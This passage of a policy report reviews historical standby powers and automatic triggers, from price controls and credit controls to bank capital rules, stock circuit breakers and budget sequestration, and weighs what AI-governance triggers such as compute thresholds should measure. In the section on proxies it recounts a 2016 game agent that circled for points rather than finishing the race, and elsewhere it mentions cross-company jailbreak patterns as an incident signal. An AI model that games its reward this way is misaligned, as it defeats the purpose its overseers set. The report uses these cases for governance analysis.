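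The Inquiry did not decide whether the Act would have been better overall, but it found that using it for a few weeks, while Parliament considered the Coronavirus Bill, would have allowed more detailed scrutiny. That seems the strongest argument for using the Act. Ministers had rejected it partly so that Parliament could examine the measures beforehand, but then imposed the most drastic ones by regulation under the 1984 Act, which does not require monthly renewal. In March 2026 the UK Government agreed to review the Act, including whether its safeguards suit pandemics, and the review is due in Parliament by March 2027.

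### Price controls for a president who opposed them

In August 1970 the US Congress gave President Richard Nixon the power to control prices, rents, wages and salaries. The Economic Stabilization Act did not require inflation to reach a set level before he could use the power. He could not set controls below the levels of 25 May 1970, but the decision was otherwise left to his judgement. Nixon did not want the power, and explained in *Statement on Signing Bill Extending the Defense Production Act* (Nixon, 1970) that he was signing only because the same bill kept essential defence powers alive. He added that if Congress believed in controls, it should make them mandatory. The House had just rejected mandatory controls by 270 votes to 11.

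The law let members of Congress tell voters that they had given the President a way to fight inflation without imposing anything themselves, and Nixon could blame them for passing a bad law. Financial History (2021) recounts that in early 1971 the Treasury Secretary, John Connally, assured Congress that the President was still not interested in using the power.

Nixon first used the standby law on a single industry, construction. Construction unions had won first-year pay rises averaging 19.6 percent in 1970, and in March 1971 he set up a committee to review their new agreements. The committee examined more than 1,500 agreements and refused to approve over a fifth of them as submitted. Average first-year rises in approved agreements fell to about 11 percent, although the figures include some weeks of the general freeze that followed.

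That freeze came on 15 August 1971, a year to the day after Nixon had approved the Act. His *Executive Order 11615* (1971), in the American Presidency Project's collection, held most prices, rents and wages for 90 days at or below their highest level of the previous month. According to *Inflation Control Under the Economic Stabilization Act*, a chapter of the administration's own Economic Report of the President (1972), officials had done little administrative planning and no organisational preparation, and the freeze surprised nearly everyone who had to run it. They had not prepared more because word would have leaked and companies would have raised their prices before the controls began.

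The same concern led the administration to choose the one form of control it could impose overnight, because a more flexible scheme would have needed weeks of public rule-writing. An emergency-planning office with 300 employees took charge, with 2,500 tax officials helping at least part of the time. The public made about a million inquiries. Tax officials carried out over 85,000 spot checks and found compliance in more than 90 percent of them. The administration judged this an outstanding success.

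After the 90 days, the administration moved to more complicated controls, which lasted in some form until April 1974. Blinder and Newton (1981), in *The 1971-1974 Controls Program and The Price Level*, estimated that by February 1974 the controls had lowered prices outside food and energy by 3 to 4 percent. Those prices then caught up rapidly, ending between zero and 2 percent below where they would have been without controls. Blinder and Newton estimated that the removal of controls accounted for most of the 1974 burst of double-digit inflation in those prices.

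Preparing in public improves the response to most dangers, but with price controls it makes the problem worse because people act in anticipation of the controls. AI rules could have a mild version of this problem if developers who expected a limit on training hurried to finish a large run before the limit took effect. A published, fixed trigger would not remove that incentive, but officials could at least write the procedures and train inspectors openly.

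### The Credit Control Act in 1980

The Credit Control Act was used only once, ten years after its enactment. *Credit Controls* (Schreft 1990) traces the Act to two members of the House of Representatives, Leonor Sullivan and Henry Reuss, who thought that high interest rates were a poor way to fight inflation. They argued that high rates hurt housebuilders and small businesses but did little to deter consumers, who look mainly at the size of the monthly payment. They wanted the President to be able to have the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, restrict consumer credit instead.

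Congress held no hearings on their amendment, which was attached to a bill on interest-rate ceilings. Lawmakers had to pass the bill before the old authority expired on 21 December 1969, and they approved it two days earlier. The amendment allowed the Federal Reserve to regulate any loan in the country if the President judged it "necessary or appropriate" for controlling inflation caused by excessive credit. Opponents in Congress warned of a credit police state.

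In 1978 President Jimmy Carter called credit controls inefficient, inequitable and costly to run. By early 1980, an election year, inflation had become a political emergency. Schreft infers from internal memos that Carter's advisers favoured restricting consumer credit for political reasons. Carter invoked the Act on 14 March.

The Federal Reserve had worked out most of its programme during February. It asked banks to keep their loan growth for the year between 6 and 9 percent. If a bank, store or other lender's total credit card and certain other consumer lending rose above its 14 March level, the lender had to deposit 15 percent of the increase with the Federal Reserve without interest. Mortgages and car loans were exempt, and the rule covered about $184 billion of the roughly $4 trillion of credit in the economy.

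Economists expected the consumer rule to be symbolic. Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve's chairman, later said that the Fed had set the limit knowing that card balances were far below their seasonal peak, so the rule could have no effect for months. But people cut up their cards and mailed the pieces to the President, and the economy "fell like a rock", as Volcker put it in an interview quoted in Kling's *forgotten macroeconomic history*. Even car sales dropped, although car loans were exempt.

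Consumer instalment credit shrank at an annual rate of 8 percent in April and a record 13 percent in May. Retail sales fell 10.3 percent between January and May, and early figures showed national output falling at an annual rate of 8.5 percent in the second quarter. The Federal Reserve halved its deposit requirements on 22 May and announced the end of the programme on 3 July, less than four months after it began. Spending and interest rates then recovered almost as abruptly as they had fallen, and rates later passed their spring peak.

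The controls did not cause all of this, since the recession had begun in January and borrowing was slowing before Carter spoke. But Schreft finds that falling consumption accounted for 79 percent of the shortfall in output, compared with an average of 35 percent in postwar recessions, which is consistent with the controls having made this one worse. The forecasting firm Data Resources estimated the total loss at $23 billion of output, under 1 percent of a year's production, and 300,000 person-years of work.

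Sullivan and Reuss had wanted credit controls to replace very high interest rates, but Carter and the Federal Reserve used them on top of very high rates. The Act also contained no prepared measure, so officials had to design one in weeks. The Federal Reserve then issued nine press releases in eight weeks to answer questions about its rules. Of the parts that make up the invented vetted-customers rule, Congress had enacted the activation step and almost nothing else.

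Congress let the Act lapse in June 1982. During the debate, Senator Jesse Helms objected that having the power creates pressure to use it, because a president who declines can look as if he isn't doing everything he could. Carter's experience supports this objection, which applies to any standby power. A narrow trigger would reduce the pressure, since a president could answer that the condition had not been met.

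### Oil plans with a number in them

After the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74, a group of oil-importing countries created the International Energy Agency under a 1974 agreement that specified when a shortage would require them to share oil. If the group lost supplies equal to 7 percent of its normal consumption, or could reasonably expect to, every member had to cut demand by 7 percent and share the available oil under a formula. If the loss reached 12 percent, the required cut rose to 10 percent. A single country that lost 7 percent could also ask for help. The trigger was close to automatic, because once the agency's secretariat found that a threshold had been met, the measures would go ahead unless members voted by a special majority to stop them.

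Members have never put the full sharing scheme into effect for a shortage across the group. After the 1979 revolution in Iran, the group's shortfall stayed below the 7 percent threshold, yet companies and governments scrambled for oil and the price more than doubled. The threshold was flawed because it was based only on the amount of missing oil, and a smaller shortage was enough to set off the panic buying and price rises that caused much of the damage.

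In 1984 members agreed on a more flexible arrangement, under which they consult and can release emergency stocks in a disruption of any size. They used it in the 1991 Gulf War, after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, during the Libyan war in 2011 and twice in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. In March 2026, after war in the Middle East choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, they agreed to release 400 million barrels, more than double the two 2022 releases combined.

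The 7 percent scheme may still have been worthwhile, because the same agreement obliged members to hold the emergency stocks that they later released. Those stocks turned out to be more useful than the trigger. But the flexible approach also has drawbacks, since members have to agree each time and a government cannot know in advance how much oil its partners will release.

The United States had more trouble getting a standby petrol rationing plan approved. A 1975 law told the President to prepare one, subject to approval by Congress. President Carter submitted a plan in early 1979, and the House rejected it in May, largely because members thought it would treat drivers in their districts unfairly. Queues at petrol stations spread across the country over the following weeks. That autumn Congress passed a law that made a plan easier to approve but harder to use, because rationing would normally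 require a shortage of at least 20 percent, far larger than the one that had caused the queues. Carter sent a revised plan in June 1980, and Congress let it become a standby plan at the end of July, but no president ever activated it.

The fight over rationing complicates the claim that people who disagree about a danger can still agree on what to do if it comes. Members of Congress accepted that a serious shortage might happen, but they could not agree on who would get how many gallons. They compromised by setting the threshold for rationing so high that few of them expected it to be reached.

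### Famous cases and forgotten ones

These seven cases are ones that left behind an official history, a public inquiry or an argument among economists, and rules tend to get that attention when something dramatic happens to them. Most of the cases are also British or American, so they are not enough to conclude that, say, standby powers usually go wrong. The forty or so extra bills that British drafters wrote before 1939 would be a better basis for estimating how often a bill drafted in advance proves useful, but the official history does not trace what happened to each one.

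How often a rule is used is also a poor measure of its value. Suppose a country has a 2 percent chance each year of an emergency that needs a particular rule. There is about a two-thirds chance that the emergency won't happen in twenty years, and the rule will look useless even if it was well worth having. An unused rule may also have prompted governments to build up stocks, or discouraged somebody from causing the emergency. But people can defend any useless rule in the same way. To tell useful rules from useless ones, one has to ask what people did because the rule existed, as with the oil stocks, and whether the rule was fit to use when its condition was nearly met. The 7 percent threshold does badly on the second question, because the 1979 crisis did not trigger it.

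A fairer study would list every standby power and draft rule held in reserve in a given past year and follow them all, including the uneventful ones. Without such a study, the cases are better evidence of how these rules fail than of how often they fail.

| Rule | Ready when needed? | Activated? | Used as intended? | Cost or result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Defence Bill and regulations | Yes, in draft by July 1937 | Parliament passed the bill on 24 August 1939 | Mostly, but ministers missed the planned last check on detention | Ample legal powers; late exchange control cost perhaps £200 million |
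| UK draft pandemic flu bill | Yes, but for supporting measures | Parliament passed an adapted version on 25 March 2020 | Partly; lockdown rested on the 1984 Act | Broad powers after three sitting days of debate |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | Yes, in law since 2004 | No | Ministers doubted that the pandemic met its conditions | Lockdown rules escaped its monthly renewal |
| US Economic Stabilization Act | The power was, the administration was not | Yes, in March and August 1971 | By a president who had opposed it, and for far longer than 90 days | Prices 3–4 percent lower by early 1974, then rapid catch-up |
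| US Credit Control Act | The power was, the programme was not | Yes, in March 1980 | Partly; it added to high interest rates instead of replacing them | A deeper recession, at an estimated $23 billion of output |
| International Energy Agency's 7 percent trigger | Yes, from the 1970s | Not for the group as a whole | Members released stocks by agreement instead | No formal sharing in 1979, but stocks that members used later |
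| US standby petrol rationing | Not in 1979; yes from July 1980 | No | No shortage reached the 20 percent condition | Queues without rationing in 1979; later value unknown |

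## Rules that a formula switches on in banking, markets and budgets

Standby powers work only if someone is willing to use them, and officials often have reasons not to. In 2020 British officials worried that invoking the Civil Contingencies Act would make the government look as if it had lost control. A supervisor who closes a bank can expect calls from the owners, the customers and their members of Congress. An automatic trigger is meant to remove this problem. Legislators agree on a formula before anyone knows exactly whom it will hurt, and the measure takes effect when the threshold is reached, without anyone having to order it. Bank regulators, stock exchanges and the US Congress have all seriously tried such triggers.

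### Bank capital and a trigger that fires late

In the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, US regulators let many failing lenders stay open, which increased losses to taxpayers and the federal deposit insurance fund. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, a set of rules that require regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below fixed levels. Capital is the value of the bank's assets, as recorded in its accounts, minus what it owes depositors and other lenders.

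These were the thresholds during the 2007–2010 financial crisis. The first two ratios compare capital with assets weighted by risk, so a business loan counts for more than a government bond. Tier 1 capital is a narrower measure of capital, mostly the owners' equity. The leverage ratio compares Tier 1 capital with all assets, without weighting them by risk.

| Category | Total capital ratio | Tier 1 ratio | Leverage ratio | Consequence |
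|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Limits on some kinds of deposit |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | The bank must file a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Stricter measures, such as dismissing managers |
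| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

A bank that misses any one of the ratios drops to the lower category.

The rules looked successful for fifteen years. The number of banks and thrifts below the thresholds fell from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, attributed part of the improvement to a strong economy and warned that capital is a lagging indicator (GAO 2007).

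A hypothetical example shows why it lags. A bank starts with $1 billion in loans, $910 million in deposits and $90 million in capital. It earns $12 million a year before loan losses and, for simplicity, pays no tax or dividends. Then some of the property developers who borrowed from it stop making payments.

| Year | Problem loans at year end | Set aside for losses | Capital at year end | Leverage ratio |
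|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 million | $10 million | $92 million | 9.2% |
| 2 | $80 million | $22 million | $82 million | 8.3% |
| 3 | $150 million | $58 million | $36 million | 3.8% |

Under the accounting rules of the time, a bank recorded a loss only once the loss was probable, and the loss came out of that year's profit first, so a missed payment did not reduce capital by itself. In the first year capital therefore rises, even though the bank already has $30 million of problem loans. In the second year the losses exceed the profit and capital starts to fall, but the ratio is still twice the 4 percent threshold. The ratio crosses the threshold only in the third year, when the bank accepts that much of the money is gone. By then the bank will struggle to raise more money from investors. Its managers also have a reason to delay recognizing the losses, because doing so brings in the regulators.

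Real banks followed much the same pattern. At banks that later failed, problem loans had reached 2.2 percent of assets by the third quarter of 2007, compared with 0.8 percent at healthy banks. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010.

GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) examined the 569 banks that fell below the thresholds between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money, with a median loss of 27.7 percent of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without crossing a threshold, with a median loss of 29.1 percent. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower where the rules had applied, but the difference was not statistically significant.

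Losses on this scale suggest that the ratio was inaccurate as well as late. If a bank's assets exceeded its debts by 2 percent on the day it closed, the insurance fund should lose very little. The loans must have been worth far less than the accounts showed, even allowing for the cost of selling a failed bank quickly.

A comparison of failed banks probably understates the benefits, because it leaves out banks that raised capital early to stay clear of the thresholds. Officials at the deposit insurer told GAO that banks often did this. Regulators also said the rules helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to spare them, which is close to what Congress had hoped for.

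Of 252 banks that failed between 2008 and September 2010, regulators had put 82.5 percent on a watch list in the two years before failure, with a median of 631 days' warning. Yet 28 percent of the 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009 faced no enforcement action, apart from any under the capital rules, until their last 90 days. Regulators waited too long when they could use their judgement, and the formula meant to make up for this delay also triggered action too late.

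GAO recommended that regulators consider earlier triggers, such as the quality of a bank's loans. When problem loans rose by one standard deviation, a bank's chance of failing within a year rose from about 2.8 percent to 7.8 percent. Problem loans are therefore a useful indicator, but a trigger based on them would raise many false alarms, because about 12 of every 13 banks at the higher level would survive the year.

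The regulators considered such triggers but did not add them, according to GAO (2023). Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank then failed in March 2023, at an estimated cost to the fund of $22.5 billion. Both had strong capital measures in 2022, according to GAO's *After 2023 Bank Failures, Here's Our Roadmap for Improving Bank Oversight*. A trigger based on fast growth might have caught them, since Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew 198 percent from 2019 to 2021, compared with a median of 33 percent among similar banks. In *Bank Supervision* (2024), GAO asked Congress to consider requiring triggers other than capital. As of February 2026, Congress had not acted.

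### Stock market halts and the magnet effect

A share index changes every second, so stock exchanges can act on it without waiting for quarterly accounts. In 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index lost 22.6 percent in a day, US exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which are rules that stop all trading after a sharp fall. Under the present rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if it falls 13 percent. Neither pause applies after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day.

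The exchanges needed several attempts to find these thresholds. The original ones were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, then equal to 12 and 19 percent. As share prices rose, the same point falls became smaller in percentage terms. The exchanges raised the thresholds in early 1997, but that October trading still stopped after a fall of only 4.5 percent, which had happened on 11 earlier days since 1945. In 1998 the exchanges switched to 10, 20 and 30 percent. Those levels proved too high in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the market dropped about 9 percent and rebounded within minutes without triggering a halt. The present levels date from 2012.

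The current US market-wide circuit breakers were first used in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The S&P 500 fell by 7 percent, enough to trigger a halt, on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, once within two seconds of the opening bell. Each time, the exchanges halted trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. One step was still manual, with staff at the futures exchange CME stopping related contracts about a minute later.

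The exchanges reviewed these events in *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). They concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market, because prices swung less after trading resumed. However, the exchanges were reviewing a system they run themselves, with advice from large trading firms. Some of the calm might also have returned without the halts, and nobody can observe the same four days without them to check.

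China's experience was much worse. Its rule, which took effect at the start of 2016, stopped trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index moved 5 percent, and for the rest of the day at 7 percent. On 4 January the first halt came at 1:12 p.m., trading resumed 15 minutes later, and by 1:33 p.m. the market had closed for the day. On 7 January it closed at around 10 a.m., half an hour after opening (times from SHINE, *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*, 2016). The regulator suspended the rule shortly before midnight, after four trading days. It said the rule had amplified volatility, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies.

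The usual explanation is the magnet effect, in which a rule for halting trading makes a halt more likely. Suppose an index has fallen 4 percent and trading will stop at 5. Traders who planned to sell that afternoon worry that they will soon be unable to, so they sell now. Their sales push the index closer to the threshold, which leads other traders to sell too. China's second threshold probably made this worse, because it was only 2 percentage points beyond the first and stopped trading until the next day. In the United States, the second threshold is 6 points beyond the first and stops trading for another 15 minutes.

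There is some good evidence for the effect:

- Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model of a market with a breaker and compared it with the same market without one. As prices approached the threshold, volatility and trading rose sharply, which made a halt more likely. Their market data supported these predictions.
- *Intraday price jumps* used detailed data on Chinese index futures. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, to give its full title, found that a price fall became more likely when a halt was imminent.

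The American evidence is mostly against a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell as a halt approaches. The World Federation of Exchanges studied March 2020 and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group adds that the index fell 6.07 percent on 11 March without reaching the first threshold of 7 percent. On the days with halts, it fell further after trading resumed but never reached the second threshold of 13 percent. In 2016 an advisory subcommittee had feared a magnet effect and wanted to move the first threshold back to 10 percent. The one person who served on both the subcommittee and the Working Group concluded after March 2020 that the change was unnecessary.

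Four halts are limited evidence. Three of them came within six minutes of the opening, after heavy selling overnight, so traders had little time to rush to sell before the threshold was reached. And a magnet effect would only raise the chance of a halt, so a single day when the fall stopped at 6.07 percent doesn't refute it. The evidence from China is also limited, because traders there had other reasons to sell, including a falling currency and the expected end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The Shanghai index lost more than a fifth of its value that January, and about half of that loss came after the breaker was removed. The effect is probably real, but its strength seems to depend on how long a halt keeps traders from selling and how close the next threshold is.

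In South Korea, a fall of 8 or 15 percent in the main index, the KOSPI, halts trading for 20 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026). The eighth halt of 2026 came on 29 July, and *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (Silva, 2026) reports another on 15 October.

The exchange also has a milder device, the "sidecar", which suspends computer-driven program trading for five minutes when index futures move 5 percent and stay there for a minute. *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) reports that it had been triggered 49 times on the KOSPI in 2026 by late September, against 26 times in 2008. On 28 and 29 July, shares kept falling after the sidecar until the circuit breaker halted all trading. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026)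 quotes critics who argue that traders rush to place orders before the pause and that more orders pile up during it. The United States abandoned its sidecar in 1999, but South Korea still uses rules that date from 2001. Automatic rules can stay in force for decades because nobody has to decide to keep using them.

Thresholds can also push people in a safer direction. Banks can move away from a threshold by holding extra capital, because each controls its own capital ratio. A single trader cannot keep the whole index from falling, so the trader's best protection is to sell before others do. AI developers would be somewhere in between, since each controls its own models but also worries about what its rivals will do before a limit takes effect.

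### Doctors' pay and the cuts Congress cancelled

Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays doctors a set fee for each service. Congress adopted the Sustainable Growth Rate formula in 1997 to control the total bill. The formula set a target for growth in spending on doctors' services by multiplying four factors: doctors' costs, the number of patients in traditional Medicare, national income per person after inflation, and the effect of new laws and regulations. If costs rose 2 percent, patient numbers 1 percent and income per person 2 percent, with no changes in the law, spending could grow by about 5.1 percent (1.02 × 1.01 × 1.02). If spending exceeded the target, Medicare had to cut fees to make up the difference.

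The formula cut fees by about 5 percent in 2002. Doctors protested, and Congress stopped the next cut, due in 2003. From then until 2014, Congress passed 17 laws to override the formula. It repealed the formula in April 2015, by 392 votes to 37 in the House and 92 to 8 in the Senate.

Cancelling a cut made the next one larger, because the formula compared all spending since 1996 with all the targets since 1996. Suppose the target is $100 billion every year and doctors' services cost $105 billion. After one year the overspending is $5 billion, and a cut of about 5 percent would stop it from growing. If Congress cancels the cut in each of the next four years, the overspending reaches $25 billion, and fees have to fall much further to recover it. Later overrides also generally required Medicare to calculate the next cut as if the override had never happened. The cut scheduled for January 2012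 was about 27 percent, and the repeal averted one of 21 percent. Congress was unlikely to let cuts that large take effect, because members feared that doctors would stop seeing Medicare patients.

The formula also gave individual doctors no reason to economise. A doctor who ordered fewer tests lost income without noticeably changing the national total, and would face the same fee cut as a colleague who ordered more. The threat of a cut did restrain spending indirectly, however, because Congress paid for most of the later overrides with savings elsewhere, largely in health programmes.

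### Automatic cuts meant as a threat

The Budget Control Act of August 2011 contained a trigger that its drafters hoped would never be used. The Act raised the limit on government borrowing, which Congress had come close to refusing to do, and in return capped annual spending. It also gave a committee of six Republicans and six Democrats until late November to agree on further savings over ten years. If Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion of savings by 15 January 2012, automatic cuts would begin a year later.

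If the committee produced no deal, officials would take the $1.2 trillion, subtract 18 percent for lower interest payments and divide the remaining $984 billion over nine years, which came to about $109 billion a year. Half would come from defence and half from other programmes. Social Security and Medicaid were exempt, and the cut to most Medicare payments could not exceed 2 percent. The cuts applied across the board, with little regard to each programme's merit. Both parties were supposed to prefer a deal, because Republicans would dislike the defence cuts and Democrats the domestic ones.

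The committee announced on 21 November 2011 that it had failed. In a televised debate in October 2012, President Barack Obama said of the cuts, "It will not happen." Congress postponed them by two months and reduced the first year's amount to about $85 billion, but the cuts took effect on 1 March 2013. Agencies put hundreds of thousands of employees on unpaid leave. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the cuts would leave the country with about 750,000 fewer jobs by the end of the year.

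The trigger failed to force agreement. Such a threat works only if each side dreads the cuts more than the other side's terms. By 2013 many Republicans preferred the cuts to higher taxes, and many Democrats preferred them to reductions in Social Security. The trigger worked better as a way to reduce spending. The cuts went ahead in 2013, but Congress later raised the spending caps in four deals that covered every year from 2014 to 2021.

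When unpaid leave for air traffic controllers began to delay flights in April 2013, Congress made an exception within days, passing a law that let the aviation agency move money to keep them at work. Research laboratories and preschool programmes got no comparable relief that spring.

### Why some automatic rules held

A trigger may fire too late, change behaviour near the threshold, or be cancelled by legislators when its effects are unwelcome. These problems need different remedies, and the remedies can conflict. Bank regulators could act sooner if they used problem loans as well as capital as triggers, but they would then intervene at many sound banks, which would lobby against the rule. Keeping the exact threshold secret might weaken the magnet effect, but someone would then have to decide when to act, and the rule would lose the main advantage of a formula.

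A formula cannot bind people who have the power to repeal it. Congress needed a new law to stop either the doctors' fee cuts or the 2013 budget cuts. It stopped the fee cuts because large majorities in both parties wanted to, but the budget cuts stayed in place because the parties could not agree on a replacement. In China, a single regulator suspended the circuit breaker overnight.

The size of the measure also matters. Since April 2013 Medicare has cut most payments to doctors and hospitals by 2 percent under the Budget Control Act. Congress suspended this cut for about two years during the pandemic but has otherwise kept it, and has extended it well beyond 2021. Yet Congress cancelled a 21 percent cut for many of the same doctors. The American circuit breaker is also a small measure, since it halts trading for 15 minutes. It also resets the next morning, whereas the doctors' formula carried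 every cancelled cut forward until the total was politically impossible.

Congress also left the prompt corrective action rules in place while regulators closed hundreds of banks. But most of these banks were small and failed one at a time. Regulators used emergency powers to help some of the largest banks because they thought letting them fail would endanger the whole system. An AI rule that delays one company's release for a few weeks is therefore more likely to stay in force after its first use than one that stops a whole industry indefinitely, but if the danger is large, a few weeks may not be enough.

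## Choosing what an AI trigger measures and where to set it

A bank's capital falls only after its loans have gone bad, so a trigger based on capital tends to fire late however carefully regulators set the threshold. People who draft AI triggers also have to choose what to measure before they set a threshold. The five main candidates are the compute used to train a model, the model's results in capability evaluations, the number of people who use it, incidents in which it causes or nearly causes harm, and the pace of AI progress in general.

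| Indicator | How early it signals | How closely it tracks danger | How easy it is to measure | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Loosely, and less so over time | Easy for the developer, hard for outsiders | Improve the model after training, or build on an existing one |
| Capability evaluations | Usually before release | Closely, if the test resembles the real task | Slow and expensive for the best tests | Train the model for the test |
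| Extent of use | After release | Well for widespread harms, badly for a single catastrophe | Easy for hosted models, very hard for downloaded ones | Count users narrowly |
| Incidents | After something has gone wrong | Very closely, for harms that have already begun | Depends on who reports | Avoid looking for incidents |
| Rate of progress | Possibly before any dangerous model exists | Indirectly | Hard, and needs data from several developers | Keep the best results private |

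The number of users is a suitable measure for harms that grow with a product's reach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) mentions it alongside compute as a possible basis for thresholds. According to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, a small system in a sensitive setting may do more harm than a large one that stays in a research laboratory. That seems right for a biased hiring program, for example, but a system that advises on weapons could be catastrophic with a single user.

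Incidents are the best evidence that a harm is real, and Bommasani and colleagues want a system for reporting them because even perfectly designed policies won't prevent every bad outcome. But unless a trigger also counts near misses, that evidence will come too late to prevent a catastrophe. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests watching for the same type of jailbreak working against two or more companies' systems within one reporting period, a pattern no single company would notice.

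The rate of progress could give the earliest warning. The research group Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It would be more worrying if AI were speeding up AI research, but that is much harder to measure. METR (2026) explained in July that few good benchmarks cover this work, most of those lack a proper human comparison, and experiments on researchers' productivity are very difficult to run accurately. Two sets of self-reported estimates put the productivity gain at around 2 times and around 4 times, so a trigger set at 3 times would fire on only the higher estimate. Even a reliable figure wouldn't identify which model to restrict, so the rate of progress is better suited to deciding how often to test models than whether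 to release one.

### Compute thresholds

Legislators have mostly chosen to measure training compute. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) is still in force. US Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

Nobody has found an amount of compute at which models become dangerous. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them specify the level above which they would prohibit training, and those levels range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers thresholds above, at and below the frontier. A threshold above the frontier would apply only to models with new and unpredictable capabilities. One at the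 frontier may apply to models that are already dangerous, and one below it is the most cautious but may burden developers unnecessarily. The paper puts the frontier at 10²⁵ FLOP, but Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3, which xAI released in early 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly fifty times as much.

Compute's great advantage as a trigger is that developers can calculate it before training begins, but outsiders find it harder to determine. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 public models it estimated were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 for which it could not confidently rule that out. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI often infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model estimated at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could easily fall below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. Regulators depend on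 developers' own figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check them.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated, partly because compute gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips rose about 49 percent a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025. At that rate, a training run that needs $100 million worth of chips today would need about $30 million worth in three years. More developers can then cross the threshold, including some far behind the leaders. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

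Developers learn to do more with the same compute, so models below the threshold become more capable. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. If that lag persists, models that run on home computers could have capabilities by the end of 2027 that only the largest models have today, and no compute threshold would cover them.

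Developers can also improve a model after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how they let it make repeated attempts or reason for longer, or embed it in software that gives it tools and a memory. For illustration, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more computation for each answer. The first model would be a factor of ten above the EU threshold and the second a factor of ten below it. Neither the EU nor the US threshold counts computation done after training.

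Extra computation at this stage costs money every time someone uses the model, and that cost once limited the problem. But *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance was falling by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for its total AI computing capacity.

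These weaknesses matter less if compute only decides which models get a closer look. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a compute threshold as a filter that leads to further scrutiny, with a way to update the threshold. Under the proposal in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, high compute would be enough to put a model in a stricter category, but low compute would not keep it out of one if other evidence pointed to danger.

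### When a proxy stops serving its purpose

In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, Winter and Bullock call this kind of failure governance misspecification, which occurs when a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what the rule is about. They borrow the idea from AI research. In 2016, for example, OpenAI researchers trained an AI agent on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of its place in the race. The agent scored highest by driving in tight circles without finishing the course, even though its boat crashed and occasionally caught fire.

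A proxy can be useful without being perfect. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but drivers and police can apply it far more easily than an instruction to drive safely. An imperfect proxy becomes a problem when it defeats the rule's purpose. The definition in Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars was overinclusive. It also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it. Rules can also be underinclusive. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons "in orbit", so the Soviet Union developed a missile that would leave its orbital path before completing a full circle. The Soviet Union agreed to ban such missiles only in 1979.

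The closest precedent for compute thresholds is probably the US export controls on supercomputers, which Winter and Bullock describe in the version of the article on the Institute for Law & AI website. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon became that fast, so officials raised the threshold in 1994, 1996 and 1999 and three more times in 2000, when it reached 85 billion. By then, anyone could link ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so no threshold for a single machine would have worked. The government still used this metric until 2006.

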